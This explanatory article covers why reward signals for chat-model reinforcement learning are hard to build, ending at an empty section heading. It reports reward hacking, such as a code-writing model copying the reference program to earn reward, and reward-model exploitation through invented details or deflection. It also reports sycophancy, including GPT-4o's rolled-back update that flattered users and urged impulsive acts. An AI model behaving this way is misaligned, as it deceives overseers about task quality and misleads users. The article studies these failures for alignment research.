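# Why cheap, stable reward signals for dialogue are hard to build

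## Why does a conversation not come with a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes an attempt and receives a numerical rating, and training adjusts the program to make highly rated attempts more likely. Developers of chat assistants use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing and, usually, to imitate sample answers. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the number that rates each of its answers is the *reward signal*, or reward.

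Rewards are easy to obtain in chess or arithmetic. A conversation has no built-in reward, so developers have to build a substitute. This can be a second model trained to imitate human ratings, a score for each step of an answer, or a language model that acts as a grader. How much the substitute matters depends on how training uses the reward.

### From a score to a changed model

In a training step, the model writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. Each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

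One widely used algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO rates each answer only against other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

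or in words, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one less likely; the size sets the strength of the push. In the basic version the whole answer shares one advantage, so a foolish sentence in the middle of a good reply gets the same encouragement as the rest. The older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates what reward to expect with a second network about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the cost of that network.

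Take eight answers to one prompt, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, and each correct answer has an advantage of 1.0. If only one is correct, the average falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The lone correct answer now has an advantage of about 2.6, and the seven others get about −0.4 each. If all eight earn the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (These figures use the population form of the standard deviation. The sample form gives about 2.5 and 0.9; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

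So a rare success affects training more than twice as much as a common one. This helps when the success is real, but it also amplifies rewards given by mistake. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips, ran into this problem. Its early, weaker models often failed to write a working program and instead copied or called the reference program they were supposed to replace. These answers were probably the only ones in their groups to earn any reward, and normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training reward without raising the quality it stands for.

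Another problem with graded scores is that dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between them. Suppose a grader gives seven replies 7.0 and the eighth 7.1. After normalization, the eighth gets 2.6, the same as the only correct solution among eight attempts at a hard maths problem, even if the 0.1 difference is noise.

To limit how far the policy drifts, GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows with the *KL divergence* between the policy and a reference copy, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. It is zero when they agree and rises as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference copy would seldom give. DeepSeek weighted the penalty at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at only 0.001 for R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*. For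 R1-Zero, it also replaced the reference copy with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty slows every kind of drift, including improvement, so it cannot make up for a reward that favours the wrong answers.

### What a rule can check

Developers can compute a reward automatically when code can check a model's answer. If they ask how many positive divisors 360 has, they tell the model to put its final answer in a box, and a few lines of code compare it with the correct answer, 24. For a programming task, the code runs the model's program against a set of tests. A reward that a rule computes in this way is a *verifiable reward*. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on verifiable rewards, one for a correct answer and one, with equal weight, for correct formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

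DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models out of that stage because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but models can still exploit rules. When *Kevin*'s developers moved to a more capable model, it still did less than they wanted. It rewrote the trivial operations in a program and left the slow ones, which were worth speeding up, untouched. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's blog post, claims that almost no nontrivial reward function is perfectly specified, and that a stronger optimiser finds more of the flaws. Developers can at least patch a flawed rule, as *Kevin*'s did by giving zero reward to any answer that fell back on the ready-made operations.

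### What is missing in a quarrel

Suppose a user writes that she and her sister fell out over their mother's care, and that her sister hasn't answered a message in three weeks. She asks what she should do. A reply might suggest writing a letter, being patient, or getting in touch through a cousin. Any of these could be good advice, so there is no single correct answer to compare the reply with. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on training chat models that developers turn to people's preferences when a task has no right answer.

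The reply also has to be kind, practical and honest about the user's own part in the quarrel, and making it more honest may well make it less kind. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request, where a good answer explains the risk, declines, cites the relevant rule and offers something safer. Checking one final item cannot cover all of that. Yet training needs a single number, so somebody or something has to decide how to weigh kindness against honesty.

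The value of a reply may also not be clear until later in the conversation. If a user wants help writing to their sister after an argument, an assistant that first asks what the argument was about has given a reply that looks thin by itself, but its value appears two turns later when the advice fits. A flattering reply reads well immediately and may lead to a worse letter. The outcome that matters most to the user is whether the two ever speak again, and this information will almost never be available for training.

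Finally, users want different things. One wants a plan, another wants sympathy, and the same person may want each at different times. Lambert notes that preferences drift, even while people are labelling data, and that they depend on context and on how the question is framed. He also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, the 1950 result that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Even if designers knew exactly what every user wanted, they would still have to choose whose preferences the reward should follow.

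Rules may still be useful for rewarding chat. Jiang and colleagues built a rule-based reward by extracting keywords from a reference answer to each prompt. A program then checked whether the policy's reply contained those keywords in the right order and matched the reference answer in features such as length and format. On a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this gave an average of 31.1 over five chat and instruction-following benchmarks, against 28.8 for training with a learned reward model. But imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the answers themselves. In the sister's case, the method would need somebody to have already written good advice, and a bad reply could also contain the words "listen" and "apologise".

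In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI that year, explained the difficulty by comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself and maximising wins. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports his thought experiment, in which people compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they like, and a reward model learns to imitate this "vibe check" from some 100,000 comparisons. Training against such a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Karpathy argued that it would not have produced a great Go player. His post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, gives two reasons: the vibes may be misleading, and the model being trained soon finds positions that score very highly by accident. The reward in Go is "cheap to evaluate and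 impossible to game", and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article or telling a joke. He thought the problem was hard but not impossible in principle, and he still considered RLHF a net benefit.

Five months later, *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much reinforcement learning could achieve when a rule supplies the reward. It did not answer Karpathy's question about open-ended tasks, and it lists writing among the tasks for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

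### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Training a model on maths and code would get around the problem if it also made the model better at conversation. DeepSeek's results were discouraging. R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. During R1's training, the stage devoted to reasoning raised the score only from 50.1 to 55.8, while the last stage, which added general prompts and learned reward models, raised it from 62.1 to 87.6. But too many things changed between stages to tell which of them mattered.

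Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated two of them, the prompts a model trains on and the kind of reward it gets. Every run started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO recipe. The prompts were competition maths, questions from many subjects gathered from the web, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which scored the whole reply without using a known answer. MATH500 in the table is a set of maths problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard is a similar contest against an older GPT-4.

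| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| maths | verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| maths | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| half maths, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

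The trained runs have similar maths scores but very different chat scores. With the same reward model, the AlpacaEval score rises from 34.3 with maths prompts to 61.2 with chat prompts, while no verifier run scored above 35.1. More checkable data did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 after training on maths alone probably came from the raw starting model learning to finish an answer, rather than from carry-over. Before training, about a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies hit the length limit, and after maths training about 3% did. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, verifier training on maths raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the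 reward model raised it to 35.1.

The maths gains also warrant some caution, because a higher maths score is weak evidence that a reward was informative. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward learning, reports that random or even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. Jiang and colleagues also found that random rewards raised their 3B Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark from 54.0 to 59.7, level with a real reward model, though a 7B version gained from neither kind of reward. Random rewards barely helped on the chat benchmarks, where the 3B model's average rose from 9.6 to 11.0. Improving chat quality, at least, seems to require a reward that carries information about it.

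It is less certain what the chat columns measure, because a language model does the judging in both benchmarks. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. The runs ranked in the same order, but their scores changed. On AlpacaEval, the chat run fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-verifier run from 29.9 to 8.9. A reward model that imitates human preferences and a language-model judge may also both favour responses that users would not. Every test was a single turn, so the study doesn't show whether any of these models got better at longer conversations.

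### Cheap and stable

If training on checkable tasks will not do, chat needs its own reward, and the first requirement is a substitute for human judgement that is fast enough to score every sample. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 44 working years. Yin and colleagues' much smaller chat run still scored about 61,000 replies. With a reward model doing the scoring, the whole run took 3.3 hours on eight graphics processors.

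The reward also has to remain stable when a policy optimises against it. A score that agrees with good judgement on the model's current answers can stop doing so as training produces answers unlike any its designers considered. GRPO then reinforces most strongly the rare answer that scores well by mistake. In the last reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

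## How is a reward learned from human judgements, and how good are those judgements?

The most direct reward for conversation is a score from a person who reads the answer. A small training run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 76,800 scores. At one minute per score, that is 1,280 hours, or 32 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Published prices for this kind of work vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected human comparisons on a large scale, estimates that each comparison of two answers cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. If every answer in the small run needed one such judgement, the total would be between about $7,700 and $54,000. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, researchers paid £9 an hour through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, plus a platform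 fee of a third. At that rate, 1,280 hours would cost about $20,500, which is within the same range. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher price of $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, which would bring the run to between $100,000 and $119,000. That price was derived from a crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 that another team reported in 2022, so it is the weakest guide of the three to what a developer would pay now.

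A company that trains chat models can afford any of these sums once, but the money buys scores for only one run, because a second run with different settings produces different answers. Human scoring would also slow training down, because each step has to wait until all 256 of its answers have scores. Ten raters would need about 26 minutes per step, and the small run has 300 steps. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 trained annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, the small run would take six to nine months.

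Language models were already cheaper than human annotators in 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human. The human figure is a per-word rate from Google Cloud's annotation service multiplied by 304 words, and it excludes the cost of training annotators. Banerjee and colleagues now put a synthetic comparison at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. In their experiments, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data improved a small model's helpfulness as much as about $13,000 of human data, and on summaries the human data never matched the synthetic data. They trained directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and used a language model to judge the results, which may have favoured data labelled by another language model. A developer who wants human judgement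 in the reward therefore has to make good use of a small amount of it.

### Learning to predict the choice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to learn a reward from human judgements for simulated robots and Atari games. They considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they asked people to judge less than 1% of the program's behaviour, trained a second network to predict those judgements, and used its output as the reward. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

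The contractors compared clips instead of scoring them because people found comparisons easier in some of the tasks. Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some gave a 1 or a 5 to a tenth of the items, while others did so for four fifths of them. Comparisons remove these differences, and the annotators' rankings agreed somewhat better with the group's when they came from comparisons. However, a comparison doesn't record whether either answer was any good.

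To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function σ, the *sigmoid*, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts the reward model to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicted each choice:

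$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means the predicted chance that a person picks A is 0.69. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.31 if she picks A and 0.69 if she picks B, so the less expected choice, B, moves the scores more than twice as far.

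These formulas use only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the scores have no fixed zero. And because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the loss doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. If advice about an estranged sister scores 1.2 and a birthday poem scores 0.8, the advice isn't necessarily better than the poem. Developers can choose a zero afterwards, though GRPO doesn't need one because it subtracts each group's average score. But no score marks a reply as good enough, and if all eight replies in a group are poor, GRPO still reinforces the best of them.

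The size of a reward gap reflects how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. A difference of 0.8 means that about 69 people in 100 would choose A. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake might produce a large gap because nearly everyone notices it, while a much deeper improvement produces a small gap if half the annotators overlook it.

### From robots to chat assistants

OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors worked on the project. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt to get more comparisons from each reading, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them all into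 one dataset. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less compute.

The reward model trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, then scored the policy's answers to 31,000 other, unlabelled prompts. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a learned reward could improve a model substantially, at least as judged by the kind of people who had supplied the comparisons.

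*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) applied this method to conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of the two. Roughly every week, the team retrained the reward model and the policy, then collected comparisons on the new policy's replies so that the data covered the kinds of answers it had started to give.

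Developers still use the same method. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to 33,000 pairs of long answers in one pass on four graphics processors, and it picked the preferred answer in 86% of new pairs. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the pairs, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81% of 300 sampled pairs. At Skywork's prices, 33,000 human comparisons would cost between $3,300 and $23,100. That is no cheaper per judgement than scoring the small run by hand, but the resulting reward model can score any number of answers in any number of runs.

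### How often do people agree?

A reward model can at best reproduce the judgements it learned from, so their quality matters. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, and actual annotators do better, though not by a wide margin. The table compares the figures from InstructGPT and from Bai and colleagues with those from three other papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected judgements of helpfulness and safety. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart.

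| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | annotators with one another | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
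| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers, on one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | each person with their own earlier choice | 68.0% |

Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. For summaries, it ranged from about 65% when the least proficient annotators compared two outputs of the same policy to about 85% when the best annotators compared the easiest pairs. The way annotators are selected might also raise agreement, but it probably isn't the main explanation. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI chose annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. However, Ouyang and colleagues' second group, which took no screening test, had higher agreement among its members than the screened annotators did.

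Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as lapses of attention or misread instructions. If two annotators shared the same underlying preference and each erred independently with probability e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². At 73% agreement, each would err about 16% of the time, and at 63%, about 25%. Such errors are tolerable because they shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them, and they average out as comparisons accumulate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that 10% of choices were random. In the summary project, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per pair and spent the rest of the budget on more pairs. Dropping unsure judgements or less reliable workers to clean the data mostly failed to improve the reward model, and often made it less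 accurate.

Other disagreement reflects differences in what people want. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses *noise* only for unwanted variation that better instructions or more care could remove, and treats disagreement that stems from annotators' beliefs and experiences as *signal*. A majority vote doesn't separate the two, because three people with different tastes can produce the same tally as three who share a taste and sometimes make mistakes.

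Asking the same person again is more informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". These figures are rough because they come from 75 repeated comparisons, and some of the mismatches may be people who moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice. Still, they suggest that people disagree with themselves nearly as often as with one another, and that slight preferences carry little information. In a dataset of judgements about harm, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of careless annotators who could be removed.

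Discussion also helps annotators agree, at least about summaries. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs of summaries they had discussed, perhaps because one could point out a mistake the other had missed. Discussion would probably help less if one annotator would want a plan for reaching her sister and the other would want sympathy, because there may be no mistake to point out.

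Crowdworkers disagree partly because they are asked for a single overall judgement. When the *Safe RLHF* team had them judge helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.7% to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. These two qualities can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although training on both kinds of data together largely solved this problem.

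A single averaged score hides differences in taste. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a reply that offers a plan over one that offers sympathy. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two replies. It would fit the same gap if every annotator preferred the plan but chose the sympathetic reply by mistake 40% of the time. In that second case the policy should offer everyone the plan, but if 40% of users do want sympathy, it should look for clues in the message or ask. The reward model scores the plan higher in both cases, so training pushes the policy towards offering it to all users.

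How much this matters depends on who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time and the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time. The small drop shows that people hired for the same project were fairly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they represent users. Of the 21 annotators in the summary project who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

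### Errors that lean one way

Collecting more comparisons cancels out random errors in human judgements, but it reinforces any bias the judges share, and the reward model learns that bias. Differences of taste don't cancel out either, but unlike a shared bias, they reflect real preferences.

The best-documented bias is towards length. In Lee and colleagues' tests, human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback to those from the starting model 73% of the time. The trained model's summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters against 132. Correcting for length lowered the estimated preference rate to 61%, which removed about half of the trained model's lead over an even split. For helpful dialogue, the same correction lowered the rate only from 64% to 61%. The correction relies on a simple statistical model of how length affects choices, and Lee and colleagues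 call it imperfect.

A small preference for length in the data can become a large one after training, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. This preference is hard to remove because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs. One attempt to balance lengths in the training data lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that suppressing length can shift optimisation pressure to other features, most likely agreement with the user and a confident tone. The evidence it cites for confident tone concerns reward models, so it is unclear how much of that effect comes from the annotators and how much from training.

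Agreement with the user has attracted the most attention, usually under the name *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Many researchers have since treated human feedback as a main cause of sycophancy. But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and a raw count of agreeable answers doesn't distinguish that from sycophancy.

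Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate them. For three sets of human comparisons, they had a language model grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model's grades matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

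| Comparisons | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues) | crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website that compares models | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are modest. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally validating, and people rewarded agreement more when the user was right about the facts than they did overall. This weakens the simple story that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. But when Chatbot Arena users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they leaned clearly towards the answer that took their side. This is worrying for conversation, because somebody asking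 about a quarrel with her sister may well be wrong in this way. These are all correlations, and a validating answer may have won because it was clearer or kinder.

A modest bias towards validating answers can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. If the answers differed in nothing else, the Bradley-Terry score gap would be about 0.36. Suppose four of eight sampled answers agree with the user, four don't, and their scores differ only by this gap. GRPO would give the agreeable answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the gap. In a real group, other differences would usually outweigh this gap. But those differences favour agreement in some groups and disagreement in others, while the bias always favours agreement.

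*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Under idealised conditions, whether training makes the policy more or less sycophantic depends on whether annotators, on average, favour answers that endorse the stance in the prompt. If they do so because they like having their opinions confirmed, the bias should be strongest when they judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena fits this prediction. HH-RLHF fits it less well, since its crowdworkers also judged replies in their own conversations, although people paid to come up with questions may not have cared much about being proved right.

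Reward models can also be more sycophantic than the modest gaps in the data would suggest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions, with and without a line in which the user proposed an answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, adding this line made the models switch to the user's suggestion on between 22% and 55% of the questions where they had ranked the right answer first, depending on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how this could happen even with sensible annotators. If most users in the data are right, annotators will mostly choose answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good without learning when.

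They propose checking how often the agreeing response is preferred for true and for false claims, then rebalancing the data before training. That is feasible for factual claims, but for the sister's quarrel someone would first have to decide who was right.

### Ratings from the users themselves

Hired annotators have to guess what somebody else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own annotators, since most of the prompts came from customers. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply knows what she wanted and whether she got it. Her rating costs the developer almost nothing, and she is one of the people the product is meant to serve.

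ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand had rated a single reply each week, OpenAI would have collected 500,000 ratings a week, about three times the size of the HH-RLHF dataset. At Skywork's prices, that many human comparisons would cost between $50,000 and $350,000. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down isn't quite a substitute for a comparison, since it rates one answer alone and most users never click. Still, OpenAI gave user ratings a larger part in training in April 2025.

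On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It reports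 no results from training with and without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release failed partly for the same reason as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The new version also did well in a trial with a small number of users. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and if those ratings favour agreeable answers, a trial that relies on them will favour an agreeable model too. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

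OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it may mean the advice was good or only that it was pleasant to read. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure of the reply to the woman writing to her sister, but it would take weeks to collect.

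## Why does a reward model fail once a model is trained against it?

Even if human judgements had no biases, a reward model would reproduce them imperfectly. Its errors are usually tolerable on answers like those in its training data, but training a policy against it changes the answers it has to score. This training favours answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Stronger optimisation for high scores therefore produces more overrated answers.

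Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which this can happen. The mildest is random error. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by

$$s \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

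If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is only 1 point better than the mean on average. The other point is error, but average quality still rises with the score.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. If the longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may learn that extra length always helps. The policy then writes answers longer than any the annotators compared, and the reward model keeps giving higher scores for length after the extra length has stopped being useful. Weak points differ between reward models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect under another.

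### The rise and fall of true quality

*Overoptimisation* means training past the point where true quality begins to fall while the measured reward still rises. Tracking it with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the *gold* score, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded its score and the gold score.

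They did this with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with *best-of-N*, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by the KL divergence. For best-of-N, they calculated it as ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

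$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate at very small distances.

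The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, which gives a peak at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b ln d − b, which gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Choosing from 16 answers gives a gain of 0.99, and choosing from 60,000 gives 1.16. The gain falls slowly past the peak because N has to grow exponentially to move the answers much further.

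Nothing similar slows the growth of d in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps. The peak's location also depends heavily on the proxy's quality. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3, so a developer who doesn't know b precisely can't calculate when to stop.

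Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model mistakenly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

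The laws describe the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, which can arise, for example, when annotators prefer answers that take the user's side. The experiments also used noise-free labels, and the gold and proxy models shared an architecture, so a reward model trained on real human comparisons may well do worse.

### What a better reward model buys

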